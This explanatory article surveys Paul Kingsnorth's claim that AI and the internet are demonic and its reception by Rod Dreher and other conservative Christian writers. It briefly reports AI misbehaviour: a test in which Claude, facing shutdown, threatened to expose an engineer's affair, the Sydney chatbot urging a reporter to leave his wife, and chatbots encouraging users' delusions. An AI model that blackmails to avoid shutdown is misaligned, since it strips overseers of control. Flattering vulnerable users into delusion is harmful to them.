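# Paul Kingsnorth's reception among religious and post-liberal conservatives

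## What does Kingsnorth say about technology and AI, and how did he reach Christian readers?

Paul Kingsnorth (born in England in the early 1970s) is a novelist, essayist and former environmental activist who lives with his family on a smallholding in the west of Ireland. He joined the Orthodox Church in January 2021. He argues that modern technology, with artificial intelligence as its latest stage, belongs to a system that is spiritual as well as material, which he calls the Machine. He made this argument first in essays and then in a book, *Against the Machine*, published in September 2025. Since his conversion he has found new readers among Christians, many of them politically conservative and some post-liberal.

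Post-liberals hold that liberalism, with its stress on individual choice and markets, breaks down the communities people need, and that politics should serve a shared good. Kingsnorth agrees with them about the harm liberalism does. In the book he describes the Machine as a liberal "anticulture", a phrase that the theologian Brad East picks out in his review for the Catholic magazine Commonweal. But Kingsnorth has no programme for government, and he accepts the name "reactionary radical" for himself. He explained the name to Freddie Sayers (2025) in *Is artificial superintelligence the Antichrist?*, an interview for the British website UnHerd, using the example of the Luddites, who smashed looms in the early Industrial Revolution. They were reacting against the factory system, but they also wanted changes that would benefit them and had no perfect past in mind. It is also unclear how many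 of his conservative readers would accept the label "post-liberal". Rod Dreher, an American Orthodox writer who has built on Kingsnorth's ideas about AI and demons, is close to the post-liberals. Ross Douthat, a Catholic columnist at The New York Times, often discusses their ideas but is not necessarily a post-liberal himself.

### From activism to the Orthodox Church

Kingsnorth began as a road protester at 21. He then worked for environmental organisations, edited and wrote for magazines, and by 2007, according to East, had lost patience with the compromises of climate activism. Two years later he co-founded the Dark Mountain Project, a network of writers and artists who no longer expected campaigning to save industrial society from ecological collapse. Its manifesto, as Front Porch Republic's *The Word and the Machine* (2025) points out, addressed other serious writers, and behind it was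 a doubt about whether writing is worth doing at all in such a time. That doubt led him to stop writing for a year after his 2019 book *Savage Gods*. He resumed in 2021 with *The Abbey of Misrule*, a Substack newsletter that had more than 77,000 subscribers by January 2026.

He told the story of his conversion in *The Cross and the Machine* (2021), an essay for First Things, an American magazine of religion and public life with a largely conservative readership. He explains in it that, as an activist, he had come to see climate change and extinction as the results of a refusal of limits. He thought that cultures teach people to live within limits and that every lasting culture has a spiritual core, so the ecological crisis was at bottom a spiritual one. This led him to look for a religion, though not yet to Christianity, which he blamed for telling people to subdue the earth. He practised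 Zen Buddhism for five or six years and then joined a coven of Wicca, a modern pagan witchcraft in which every initiate is a priest.

The rest of Kingsnorth's conversion story is personal experience. He dreamed of Jesus, fell violently ill on the way into a coven ritual, and felt a sudden love for everyone in the room at a concert at his son's music school, after which he knew he was a Christian. A Romanian Orthodox priest baptised him in the River Shannon. He writes that there is no point in arguing with him about this, but also that his faith is not irrational. When he writes about AI, he again relies on something he senses and treats the evidence as secondary.

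First Things readers thus learned about Kingsnorth's conversion and his criticism of technology in the same essay, which he ends with a choice, "the Cross or the machine". The interviews listed on his website give some idea of how his audience changed. Boston Review interviewed him in 2017 and the literary site LitHub in 2020, followed by Front Porch Republic, a localist journal, in 2021 and Plough, a Christian quarterly, in 2022. First Things later had him give its annual Erasmus Lecture, which divided the people who had welcomed him. Kingsnorth says his own position has not changed. He told Plough in 2023 that people had called him a communist twenty-five years earlier for defending small places and simple living, and that they now assumed he was on the right.

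### The Machine and the Four Ps

Kingsnorth uses "the Machine" to mean the combined system of technology, capital, state power and habits of mind that he thinks is replacing natural and traditional life. He took the word from the Welsh poet R. S. Thomas and much of the idea from the American historian Lewis Mumford, who wrote of a "megamachine" that first appeared in ancient Egypt, with slaves as its parts. In *Six Ways to Resist the Machine* (2025), an essay for Plough, Kingsnorth describes it as a meeting of money, government and coercive technology that makes war on roots and limits. In his account, gadgets are the outward form of a way of seeing people as cogs and the earth as a mechanism to take apart and rebuild. In the book he also calls the Machine a tendency within us, and the breadth of this definition has bothered several reviewers.

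Kingsnorth agrees with the historian Eugene McCarraher that the modern West still worships, but has changed what it worships. Many other historians say the West became "disenchanted", meaning that it stopped seeing the world as sacred. If McCarraher is right, the Machine is an idol, and Christians already have much to say about idols. This does much to explain why Christian magazines took up the idea so readily, when a purely economic critique of technology might have interested fewer of them.

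Kingsnorth says the Machine destroys a culture that rests on the Four Ps: people, place, prayer and the past. He does not treat them as a strict test, since nomads have rich cultures without a fixed place. But he thinks a people that loses more than one of the four has little chance of carrying its story through time, and that its members become consumers. He says the Machine offers four substitutes: science, self, sex and screens.

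### The 2023 essay on AI

Kingsnorth's main statement on AI is a 2023 newsletter essay, "The Universal". The Free Press, an American online outlet, ran a shortened version the day after a piece by the investor Marc Andreessen on how AI would save the world. Touchstone, a conservative Christian magazine, printed it as *AI Demonic* (2023), and Kingsnorth included a version in the book. He says at the start that he will not try to prove anything, and instead asks four questions whose answers build on one another.

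Kingsnorth first asks why digital technology feels so different from earlier inventions. His main evidence is a conversation between Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter, and a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney. The chatbot produced messages about wanting to be free, powerful and alive, and told Roose to leave his wife. Kingsnorth reads the transcript as the words of a being struggling to be born. But the wish for freedom was a response to Roose asking what Sydney would do with no rules or filters, a question that invited that kind of fantasy. Kingsnorth also cites claims from a talk by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology, that AI was gaining abilities quickly and mysteriously.

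Next he asks what impulse drives the work. He cites Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist, who held that every tool extends a human capacity, as a club extends the fist and a wheel extends the legs. In 1964 McLuhan wrote that electric media extend the nervous system and that the last stage would be a technological simulation of consciousness. Kingsnorth thinks this account is correct but incomplete, and that a materialist culture cannot see the rest. Older cultures spoke of an unseen realm with demons in it, and he suggests that these technologies may be coming from there.

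In the third step, Kingsnorth asks the reader to take this literally. The journalist Ezra Klein had reported that many AI developers, when he pressed them on why they build something they fear, seemed to feel a responsibility to "usher" a new form of intelligence into the world. Kingsnorth observes that to usher is to guide someone in, and asks who that someone is. He quotes transhumanists, who want technology to carry people beyond their biological limits, saying that they are building God. He also draws on Rudolf Steiner, the Austrian occultist who founded anthroposophy. In a 1919 lecture, Steiner described a spirit named Ahriman, after a Zoroastrian demon, as a cold, calculating being of pure matter who was at work in science and economics and would take physical form in the coming age. In 1986 David Black, a computer scientist, proposed that networked computers would supply the body.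 Kingsnorth says plainly that he does not accept Steiner's theology, but he keeps the picture, in which the internet is a nervous system, data centres and devices are a body, and the words and images that people put into it every day are building a mind.

The essay is powerfully written, but the links in its argument are weak. Klein chose the word "usher" to summarize what developers seemed to feel, so its dictionary definition is little evidence of what they believe. Kingsnorth also changes what is being ushered in. Klein wrote of a new form of *intelligence*, but later in the essay Kingsnorth has developers ushering in a new *consciousness*, inside quotation marks, and by the time he spoke to Sayers in 2025 it was a new *being*. He changes McLuhan's meaning too. McLuhan was describing our own nervous system, extended outward, but Kingsnorth treats it as somebody else's.

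### How the factual claims have held up

Several of the essay's supporting facts came from a talk by Harris and Raskin. Techdirt criticised the talk in *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* for presenting AI as a monster with purposes of its own. The essay's facts from the talk are best read as claims made in early 2023.

Kingsnorth says that over half of the people developing AI saw at least a ten percent chance of it causing human extinction. This probably goes back to a 2022 survey of researchers who had published at two leading conferences, not all of whom build AI systems. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that survey and a larger one from 2023. Of the 738 people who took part in 2022, only 162 received the question about humans failing to control AI. In 2023, 661 people answered the same question,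 and 51% gave at least a ten percent chance of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The share was 47% and 41% for other wordings, and 38% for a more general question about extremely bad outcomes. Kingsnorth's "over half" therefore holds for only one wording, which covered severe disempowerment as well as extinction. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

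Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suspected that funders close to the effective altruism movement, which has long campaigned on existential risk, had influenced the survey's framing. The organisers replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same 5% median as everyone else. In a different survey, from Responsible AI UK, only 3% of researchers named out-of-control AI as their greatest worry. Both results can be true, since a person can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misuse this year. Kingsnorth also has better evidence now for his broader point, that developers fear what they are making, than he had when he made it. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, publicly put the odds of extinction within a decade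 above 10%.

"Theory of mind" is the ability to work out what other people believe or intend. Kingsnorth wrote that in 2018 AI had none, that by November 2022 it had reached the level of a seven-year-old, and that it might surpass adults within a year. The comparison with a seven-year-old comes from tests that the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski ran on language models. Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, soon showed that trivial changes to the puzzles, such as making a container transparent, caused the model to fail. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues reported in Nature Human Behaviour that GPT-4, a stronger model, matched or beat people on several such tests, though not all, which partly supported Kingsnorth's forecast. Kingsnorth also called theory of mind a key indicator of consciousness, but correctly predicting where a character will look for her chocolate does not show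 that a system has experiences.

The story that English-trained models had "secretly taught themselves" Persian can be explained by how language models are trained. They learn from web text in many languages, including Persian, so when engineers then train them to answer questions in English, the skill can carry over to the other languages. The transfer surprised some developers, but it was not secret, and one commenter under Kingsnorth's original post objected to the story at the time. In a reply there that seems to be his, Kingsnorth says he is writing about the whole internet and that AI is only the latest manifestation of something much bigger.

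That reply is fair to the structure of his argument. His picture of a body acquiring a mind never depended on the claims about Persian and the seven-year-old, so it survives without them, but those claims also never gave a sceptic any reason to accept it. He was more open about the real premise when he spoke to Plough, saying that anyone who takes the Christian worldview seriously has to believe in demons, and that demons will work through technology because it holds our attention all day. The argument depends almost entirely on whether one takes that worldview seriously, and on whether a Christian who does must also accept that demons work through technology.

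### What he said in 2025

By September 2025 Kingsnorth was speaking more cautiously. Sayers asked him whether an external force was showing itself in AI, or whether that was just Silicon Valley rhetoric. Kingsnorth answered that as a Christian he believed in external forces of evil, but that it is easy to predict the Antichrist, the final adversary who takes Christ's place in Christian teaching, "every five minutes". He called his view a feeling and an intuition that he was not trying to prove. When Sayers read him the sentence from the book about a body beginning to come to life, he stood by it, but he would not say whose mind it was. It might be the Antichrist, a man, something demonic or something humans had made, though he was not sure that humans can make a mind at all. He thought that within five years either AI would turn out to be a bubble and the fuss unwarranted, or the world would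 be in a situation it had never faced before.

### Technological ascesis

The essay's fourth question is how to live with all this, and Kingsnorth's answer is technological ascesis, or self-denial in the use of technology. The Greek word means exercise, and Christians have long used it for fasting and the other disciplines of monks and hermits. He describes a moderate and a radical form, which in Plough he calls "cooked" and "raw", after a distinction he found in the anthropologist James C. Scott. Officials in imperial China called the hill peoples at the empire's edge "cooked" barbarians if they had submitted to the state, and "raw" if they lived beyond its reach and owed it no labour. The officials distrusted both, because they suspected the cooked of quietly helping the raw.

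The cooked ascetic lives inside the Machine and sets limits, and Kingsnorth counts himself as one. He has no smartphone, will not scan QR codes or use a state digital currency, and in 2023 was turning his computer off at weekends. He still publishes on the internet because he earns his living that way. He warns people who keep to their limits that there will be jobs they cannot take and clubs they cannot join.

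The raw ascetic takes a hammer to the smartphone, gives up the internet for good and joins others to build an offline community, with the Amish as a guide. Kingsnorth admits that his own account of AI pushes in this direction. If people's time online is helping to build their replacement, spending less time there is hardly an adequate response, and many of the cooked may eventually have to go raw or be absorbed. He has not gone raw himself, so his own practice would be too weak if his darkest reading were correct. He was ambivalent about sabotage when he spoke to Sayers. He said that bombing data centres that were developing superhuman AI "would be a good idea" but that someone would rebuild them, and that destroying a life-destroying technology is justifiable only if nobody is harmed.

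Kingsnorth told Sayers he would never use AI. Three months later, in Plough, he wrote that he had never willingly engaged with an AI and never would if he could help it, but that the question now was whether he would even know if he were doing so.

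## How did Rod Dreher and other Christian writers take up the claim that AI is demonic?

Rod Dreher and Kingsnorth were discussing technology and the demonic before Kingsnorth published his essay on AI. Dreher writes prolifically on Substack and is best known for *The Benedict Option* (2017), which urges Christians to form communities that can keep the faith alive while Western civilization declines. He joined the Orthodox Church in 2006, fifteen years before Kingsnorth. In 2014 he read Kingsnorth's essay about visiting a painted prehistoric cave in the Pyrenees, and it made him think Kingsnorth might one day become Orthodox too.

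### Technology as false enchantment

Dreher went to County Galway to interview Kingsnorth for a book on re-enchantment, which means recovering a sense that the world is full of God's presence and of spiritual beings, good and evil. The American Conservative published the first half as *The Paul Kingsnorth Interview, Part I* (2023). Kingsnorth told him that modern people are still enchanted, but by the wrong thing. He argued that someone enchanted by technology is admiring what people made, and so ultimately himself, rather than something outside himself, such as a rainforest. He compared life with a smartphone to being "elf-shot". In Anglo-Saxon lore, a person hit by an elf's arrow lost his memory and wandered in the woods until somebody took him home.

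Kingsnorth then said that enchanting yourself with your own technology is "closer to demonic enchantment". He explained this through Lucifer, who is in love with himself and cannot see why he should do what God wants. "Demonic" here refers to the sin of pride. AI came up alongside genetic engineering and artificial wombs as one of several attempts to become gods, and Kingsnorth did not suggest in this part of the interview that spirits speak through devices. Dreher told Kingsnorth that his own research had already taught him that the more people control nature, the less mysterious it seems to them.

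The book, *Living in Wonder*, followed in 2024. In an interview with Daniel Oppenheimer, *American Demons* (2024), Dreher said he warns in it against three false forms of enchantment: the occult, psychedelic drugs and technology. His warning about technology is very close to what Kingsnorth had said in Galway. Dreher also told Oppenheimer that the greatest danger facing humanity is the surrender of our humanity to technology, specifically to AI. He gave a reason that had little to do with demons. He fears what people will do with more powerful tools once they have forgotten the biblical teaching that humans bear God's image and are also fallen, and his example was Germany, which was among the most advanced nations on earth when it used its science for mass murder.

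### Exorcists, UFOs and C. S. Lewis

Dreher's belief that spirits might use these machines owes more to other sources, including the exorcists he met while researching the book. They told him that evil spirits can attach themselves to psychological wounds and convince the sufferer that life is not worth living, although he thinks mental illness is rarely demonic in origin. He had a personal reason to believe them. In September 2024 his confessor, an Orthodox priest trained in exorcism, prayed over him for twenty minutes. Dreher felt nothing at the time but woke the next morning free of a depression that had lasted for years. It had not returned when he spoke to Oppenheimer six weeks later.

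Dreher also draws on Diana Pasulka, an American scholar of religion who has written about scientists and technologists who believe nonhuman intelligences send them ideas. He uses her work on UFOs to treat aliens and AI as two cases in which clever people welcome a higher intelligence without asking whether it is good.

The third is C. S. Lewis's 1945 novel *That Hideous Strength*, in which scientists keep a dead man's head alive and take orders from it. They believe they have made an oracle, but demons are speaking through it. Dreher compared AI to this head in a 2025 newsletter post, writing, "That's what I think AI might be, at least in part." The journalist Andrew Brown quotes the post in *Are there really demons in the machine?* (2025), published in the Anglican newspaper Church Times. Lewis's image suits chatbots much better than Kingsnorth's talk of self-worship does, because it has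 a man-made object that talks and somebody else speaking through it.

### The chatbot stories

Dreher began writing about particular chatbots in 2023. RealClearReligion's *Is AI Demonic?* (2025) describes a newsletter post from that year in which he looked into a YouTube video by a father whose son had talked with a chatbot. The boy asked the chatbot whether it was a disembodied spirit. After some back and forth, it replied that it was a demon and its father was Satan, but that it was a nice demon.

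John Daniel Davidson, a conservative journalist, tells what seems to be the same story in a book on the return of paganism. As Patheos' *Are Demons Using AI?* summarizes it, the boy was thirteen and the program was built to imitate celebrities. In messages full of smiley faces, it claimed to be thousands of years old and to like talking through AI because it had no body. In Crisis Magazine's *Unholy Ghost in the Machine?*, a Catholic priest tells the podcaster Michael Knowles about a similar case, a viral TikTok video of a chatbot that called itself a Nephilim, one of the giants of Genesis, and a son of Satan. If all of these accounts go back to one father's video, several people have repeated a single incident that now looks like a pattern.

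Dreher's 2025 post drew on better-documented harms. The New York Times had reported on people whose conversations with ChatGPT had led them into delusions. When one newly single man asked whether the world was a simulation, he received replies encouraging the idea, along with advice to stop his anti-anxiety medication and take more ketamine. Dreher also discussed a lonely mother of two who believed she had discovered "interdimensional communication" and whom police later charged with domestic assault.

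Dreher told Oppenheimer that most of the people whose supernatural stories appear in his book came to him through acquaintances who vouched for them, and that he left out those whose accounts he did not find convincing. He at first doubts his own strange experiences too, because he thinks believing a false spiritual experience is riskier than rejecting a true one. By those standards, a stranger's video of his son's chatbot is poor evidence.

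### A mind in the network, or a spirit in the chatbot

Kingsnorth and Dreher, often mentioned together as people who think AI is demonic, make different claims. Kingsnorth suspects that one mind is forming in the whole network. His *Rage Against the Machine*, the Free Press version of his essay, opens by calling the internet, not AI, a disaster for the human race. Wayfare's *The AntiChrist Is Hiding Inside Your Smart Fridge*, a review of his book, also emphasizes the network, describing the Antichrist as a system whose body is the world's roads, cables and wires. The reviewer is more definite about this than Kingsnorth was with Sayers. Dreher suggests that spirits older than humanity may speak through particular chatbots, which on his account need not have minds of their own.

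If Dreher is right, Christians can stay safe by not consulting chatbots, much as they have long avoided séances. That would not be enough on Kingsnorth's view, because even the two men's newsletters feed the internet he believes is waking up. A transcript of a strange chatbot conversation is relevant to Dreher's claim but hardly to Kingsnorth's.

Neither man keeps strictly to this distinction. Kingsnorth used the Sydney transcript, a conversation with one chatbot, as evidence about the network. In 2025 he appeared on The Russell Moore Show, a podcast hosted by an evangelical theologian at Christianity Today. The programme notes for the episode, *Paul Kingsnorth on the Dark Powers Behind AI*, summarized his view as that the internet is a giant Ouija board and AI an "invocation". A Ouija board is a channel, and Dreher has likewise called AI interfaces "high-tech Ouija boards". By 2025 an ordinary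 listener would have had trouble telling the two claims apart.

### How the idea spread

Talk of demons in AI predates Kingsnorth's essay. Media Matters' *Daily Wire host warns "evil spirits can use" AI* (2023) reports that on 9 March 2023, while discussing a woman whose AI companion had turned on her within eleven messages, Knowles said that evil spirits can use AI. Davidson made a related argument in The American Mind (2024), comparing AI's developers to the builders of Babel and quoting their talk of "creating god". He also said that some of them called the new chatbots "Golem-class AIs", but that phrase comes from Harris and Raskin, who were warning about the technology in the talk Kingsnorth had relied on.

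Other Christian writers developed Kingsnorth's version of the claim. The most careful attempt is Casey Shutt's essay for Mere Orthodoxy, an American Protestant journal. Shutt, a pastor in Oklahoma City, says he cannot get Kingsnorth's essay out of his mind. He starts with the unease of the people who make and study AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, fears that the systems might take over, and Sam Altman of OpenAI admits to moments of "vertigo". Shutt observes that makers of electric cars share no such fears. He grants that this proves nothing about dark powers and turns to the Bible for the rest of his argument.

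In Genesis 11 the builders of Babel use new technology to win a name and safety for themselves without God, whereas in the next chapter God promises Abram both as a gift. Shutt therefore treats Babel as the model for every human attempt to build a kingdom apart from God. He argues that such attempts are never merely human, citing Paul's statement to the Ephesians that they battle cosmic powers of darkness rather than flesh and blood. He also reads the taunt against the king of Babylon in Isaiah 14 as becoming a taunt against Satan, who wanted to set his throne above the stars. Shutt concludes that if demons stand behind Babylon, they may well stand behind Silicon Valley.

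Shutt admits in a footnote that interpreters since the Reformation have tended to read the Isaiah passage as the boast of an arrogant king, and that he is siding with some of the early church fathers against them. Even if his interpretation is right, it tells us little about AI, because his argument would apply equally to any proud and powerful enterprise, such as the Roman roads or the Apollo programme. To connect it to AI in particular, Shutt adds that most of our fears about AI involve deception, from cheating students to deepfakes and fake romance, and that the devil is the father of lies. This account is selective. Hinton fears losing control of AI, and a student who passes off a chatbot's essay as his own is doing the lying himself.

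*Against the Machine?* (2025), a review in the conservative Catholic magazine Crisis, calls the AI chapter one of the most illuminating in Kingsnorth's book and says it "only confirms my suspicions that AI is demonic". The reviewer criticizes much of the rest of the book. He finds the Machine almost indistinguishable from modernity in general, and he says that if technology really is an unqualified evil, Kingsnorth should throw out his computer and farm the fertile land he owns. The reviewer himself favors Aristotle's golden mean, which he takes to mean using technology in the right way, for the right reason and toward the right end. He does not explain how this rule could apply to something demonic. He may mean to exempt AI from it, or he may be using "demonic" loosely.

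### Testing the argument

Much of the case rests on how developers talk. But an engineer who says he is building God reveals his hopes, his vanity or his marketing plan, not what the machine contains. The imagery is also widely shared by now. Shira Chess, a media scholar, argues in The MIT Press Reader's *A Demon in a Box?* that much public talk about chatbots assumes a spirit trapped in a box. Believers and developers may be using the same stories without either group confirming the other's. The notes to Moore's programme contain a different argument, that the idea sounds insane until you realize the makers do not fully understand their systems either. Developers do lack a full account of how billions of numbers combine to produce a given answer, but that gap is no more evidence for demons than for anything else.

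The chatbots' own statements have an ordinary explanation. Language models learn from writing that includes ghost stories, *Faust*, accounts of possession and decades of science fiction about machines that become conscious, and their later training teaches them to follow a user's lead. If a boy asks a program built for impersonation whether it is a disembodied spirit, a demon is one of the likelier characters for it to play. In Davidson's version, the chatbot also questioned the boy to learn more about him, which a program with no other access to his life would have to do but a spirit thousands of years old might not.

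Much the same is true of Loab, a haggard, red-cheeked woman who kept appearing when the artist Steph Swanson was experimenting with an image generator in 2022. Shutt cites her as one reason for concern. But Swanson was "crossbreeding" the pictures, feeding earlier images back in with new ones, so one would expect the results to look alike. Another Mere Orthodoxy essay, *Augustine, AI, and the Demon Heuristic*, finds "something of the demonic" in strange outputs from early GPT models, though such outputs are good evidence only that the models are odd.

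Shutt replies that even if the computer scientist Jaron Lanier is right that AI is only a tool, with no intelligence in it, a spirit could still use it for its own ends. The logic is sound, since you can describe a hammer completely without knowing who is swinging it. But it makes the claim very hard to test, because a demon would pretend to be nice, so friendly answers fit the claim as well as cruel ones. Shutt himself says that the truth will probably not come out "until the eschaton", the end of the world.

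Dreher's narrower claim can be tested a little further. A language model uses its stored numbers and the conversation so far to compute how likely each possible next piece of text is, and a random draw then picks one. The same numbers, conversation and draws produce the same text, apart from small effects of the hardware. Anyone who had all three could therefore rerun a frightening conversation on a computer with no internet connection. If the same words came out, no spirit need have intervened while the chatbot was producing them. If a chatbot gave a user some private fact that was in neither its training data nor the conversation, that would count in Dreher's favour. A believer could still say that the spirit acted earlier, on the engineers or the training text, which is Shutt's untestable claim again, or that it acts on the user.

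The second version has a long Christian history, which First Things' *Demons and ChatGPT* draws on. The essay starts from the same New York Times report as Dreher's post but denies that ChatGPT has a mind or a soul. It then turns to Augustine, who thought the entrails and bird flights that diviners studied meant nothing in themselves. He held that diviners' hidden vices led them to see messages there, and that demons encouraged the mistake. On this view, no one can say whether demons are behind a given chatbot, and the remedy is to watch one's own attention. The essay also claims that ChatGPT will never be able to make a judgment, a risky claim that its argument doesn't need, since Augustine's account would apply even to a very capable machine. This version of the demonic reading is the easiest to defend because it puts the danger in the user, but it gives no reason to think AI more demonic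 than anything else that people consult too eagerly.

### Christians who doubt it

Several Christian writers take demons seriously but are more cautious than Dreher. Brad East, who reviewed Kingsnorth in Commonweal, also reviewed Dreher's *Living in Wonder* in Christianity Today's *Make Christianity Spooky Again* (2024). He thinks a new book by Dreher deserves attention because Dreher is good at sensing where the culture is going, but he finds him overconfident about aliens and Silicon Valley. *The Old Magic is Still About*, a newsletter essay, instead credits Dreher with a good balance between gullibility and excessive scepticism.

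Addison Hodges Hart, who writes a newsletter on Orthodox themes, takes a middle position. He does not rule out that spiritual forces could become involved with AI, as he believes they sometimes have with Ouija boards. But he says his view is not a "satanic panic" and that AI on a limited, regulated scale is not a portal to the demonic. He worries more about AI's power to disturb minds and about manufacturers who blame the victims.

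Other writers use the language of demons without claiming that AI is literally demonic. *demonic possession and artificial intelligence*, by an academic who taught a seminar on Aquinas's angels and demons, uses possession only as a model of what it is like to lose control of one's own actions. In Seen & Unseen's *Are AI chatbots actually demons in disguise?*, a scholar of early Christianity points out that ancient Christians classed the sort of illusion chatbots create as demonic. Such analogies can be illuminating, but they cannot support Dreher's literal claim, and a reader who sees only the headline may not notice the difference.

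Brown asks whether it matters if the demons are real. He thinks the belief could help people who already see the world as full of spirits, by reminding them that some spirits are malevolent deceivers. He himself offers a natural explanation, that evolution has primed us to see purpose everywhere and training has primed the machines to pick up our cues, flatter us and keep us talking. Warning people about deceiving spirits seems right as practical advice for a cautious believer, but it could be bad advice for someone already in trouble. Warned about demons, the mother who thought she had found a spirit in ChatGPT would hear that she was right about the spirit and wrong only about its character. Talk of demons can also draw attention away from the company that designed the flattery.

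### Dreher's position in 2026

In March 2026, The Atlantic published *Rod Dreher's Demons*, a profile by Robert F. Worth, who is a liberal and not a believer. Worth had the impression that the demonic is partly a metaphor for Dreher, a way of talking about the psychic disturbances of the age. In *The Atlantic Profiles Your Working Boy*, Dreher wrote that he at first thought Worth had got this wrong, but found it plausible on a second reading. He wrote that he absolutely believes in demons, but about AI he would say only that it "could be — could be — a vector for literal demons". Even if it is not, he expects people to treat it as a kind of god or demon, because it will seem to them to be an intelligence without a body.

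This is much more cautious than others' summaries of him, and its second half doesn't depend on spirits existing. It is also close to the theme of his conversation with Douthat on the New York Times podcast *Interesting Times*. They talked mostly about "Weimar America", Dreher's fear that the United States is drifting towards a homegrown tyranny, and about the dangers of granting godlike powers to technology. If people are granting these powers, they can in principle stop, though Dreher doubts they will.

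Dreher's evidence has also changed. In the newsletter where he answered Worth, he reprinted a viral list of AI safety incidents, including a test in which Anthropic's model Claude, facing shutdown, threatened to expose an engineer's affair in 84% of runs. Researchers had set up that situation to see what the model would do, so it is much better evidence than a video of somebody's son, but it suggests that the machine is dangerous rather than demonic. Dreher said he had checked the list with Grok, an AI chatbot, and assured his readers that every claim on it was true.

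## Where do conservative readers accept his critique of technology, and where do they reject it?

Conservative reviewers of *Against the Machine* argued about capitalism, reason and whether modern comforts are worth what people give up for them, and they wrote less about demons than Dreher had. Many sided with Kingsnorth on capitalism, including some whom one would expect to defend it.

### The common ground

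Kingsnorth holds that technology is not neutral, because a tool changes what people do and want, whatever they first meant to use it for. Part of his evidence comes from his own career, during which he watched environmentalism go from asking for a slower and simpler life to campaigning to cover wild land with "glass and metal" and track what everyone consumes. J. C. Scharl, a poet and playwright, retells this story in Religion & Liberty Online's *Rage Against the Machine. Or Don’t* and concludes that even organised resistance to the Machine can end up serving it.

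Scharl accepts most of Kingsnorth's critique, even though her review was published by the Acton Institute, an American think tank that makes a religious case for free markets. She warns that libertarians will dislike his phrase "money power", and she finds his introduction twee. She also tells older readers who have done well out of modern life that people past working age are of no use to the Machine, and that, having uprooted the old towns of the Rust Belt, it could threaten the suburbs and Social Security next.

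Michael Hanby, a Catholic philosopher and longstanding critic of liberalism, reviewed the book for First Things in *Sage Against the Machine*. He endorses Kingsnorth's complaint about conservatives who defend an "oligarchic capitalism" that destroys the things they say they value. Scharl traces this destruction to the separation of home and work. Families used to make much of what they used at home, but now people leave home to earn money and buy what they no longer make. On this view, conservatives who praise both the family and every new market are helping to weaken the family.

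Kingsnorth is at least as hard on the left. He says that "Machine Greens" focus on climate change because it lends itself to numbers and technical solutions, and that they neglect soil erosion and mass extinction. Hanby agrees, and is even more pessimistic than Kingsnorth about politics. Using AI as his example, he argues that law cannot regulate what nobody has anticipated, and that even the people who build a technology often cannot imagine its effects until it exists. This is too strong as a general rule, because governments learned to regulate railways, cars and medicines after they were in use. The argument is more persuasive for a technology that changes faster than a legislature can act.

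Other conservative outlets have also been friendly. The Washington Free Beacon's *Witness to the Great Unsettling* calls the book provocative and wise, and Touchstone was still reprinting Kingsnorth's newsletter essays on machine intelligence in its November/December 2026 issue.

### Reason

Hanby thinks Kingsnorth's vision is true "both in its broad strokes and in the particulars", and he wishes he had written the book himself. His one serious objection is to Kingsnorth's claim that reason "has always been little more than a fiction", which Kingsnorth supports with the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's book *Descartes' Error*. Hanby replies that Descartes's idea of reason was historically new, and that early modern thinkers made reason more powerful by narrowing its purpose to little more than measuring and calculating. He argues that anyone who now rejects reason altogether has accepted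 that narrow definition and rejected the older idea of reason too.

Hanby draws the older idea of reason from Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian. Aquinas derived the Latin *intelligere*, to understand, from *intus legere*, to read what is inside. The senses and the imagination know only a thing's outward features, but the intellect grasps what the thing essentially is. Reason in this sense is compatible with love and mystical experience, and all three come together in the Christian hope of seeing God. But if the world consists only of quantities, things have no inside for the intellect to read, and the only test left for an idea is whether it works.

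Hanby insists on this for a practical reason. People who resist the Machine will have to argue that its account of the world is false, and they can't do that if they have given up on argument. He also notes that Kingsnorth dismisses reason but then turns to brain science to settle questions that belong to philosophy and history, which again makes science the final authority on nature.

Hanby's argument has a further consequence for AI, which he leaves mostly unstated. If intelligence is calculation, a machine that calculates well enough is intelligent, and Kingsnorth has little ground for denying it. Aquinas's definition would let a Christian say that a machine can solve hard problems without understanding anything. But it also counts against Kingsnorth's suspicion that a mind is forming in the network, unless that mind comes from outside the network.

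Kingsnorth could hardly accept this remedy as it stands, because in the book he blames Augustine and Aquinas for helping to separate humanity from nature and nature from God. Sayers listed the moments when Kingsnorth suggests things went wrong, including Aquinas, Duns Scotus and the schism between the Eastern and Western churches, among other things. The quarrel is therefore partly an old one between Orthodox and Catholic Christians. Hanby complains that Kingsnorth leaps from Aquinas to the "disenchanting" world of Descartes and Francis Bacon within a sentence. Hanby seems right on that narrower point, because someone who thinks Aquinas led to Descartes has to show how.

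Charles Carman raises a similar problem in *The Cassandra of 'The Machine'*, published in winter 2026 in The New Atlantis, an American journal about technology and society. He compares Kingsnorth with one of his main sources, the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist. In *The Master and His Emissary*, McGilchrist argues that the brain's left hemisphere analyses and manipulates parts while the right sees the whole, and that the left should serve the right but has taken over in the modern West. Kingsnorth uses this to describe how the Machine sees, listing reason and money together as features of its gaze.

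McGilchrist, however, credits the left hemisphere with helping to achieve "nothing less than civilisation itself" and says he is passionately opposed to anyone who would abandon clarity and precision. Carman cannot tell whether Kingsnorth agrees, or whether, for example, he would count a definition by Aristotle as good for humanity or Boolean logic as Machine thinking. He wishes Kingsnorth had discussed such disagreements openly.

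The book contains the beginning of an answer, a line about being "reasonable rather than rational" and telling intelligence apart from wisdom. Carman quotes it and finds no explanation of the difference. Kingsnorth kept closer to McGilchrist when he spoke with Sayers a few weeks before Hanby's review. He said that the left hemisphere is supposed to serve the right, and that people have become very good at going to the moon and examining the genes of fruit flies but may have sacrificed a more important way of seeing to do so. Hanby and Carman could both accept this complaint about priorities. McGilchrist himself seems untroubled, and in his endorsement on the publisher's page he calls the book the most powerful and important he has read in years.

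### A definition that covers nearly everything

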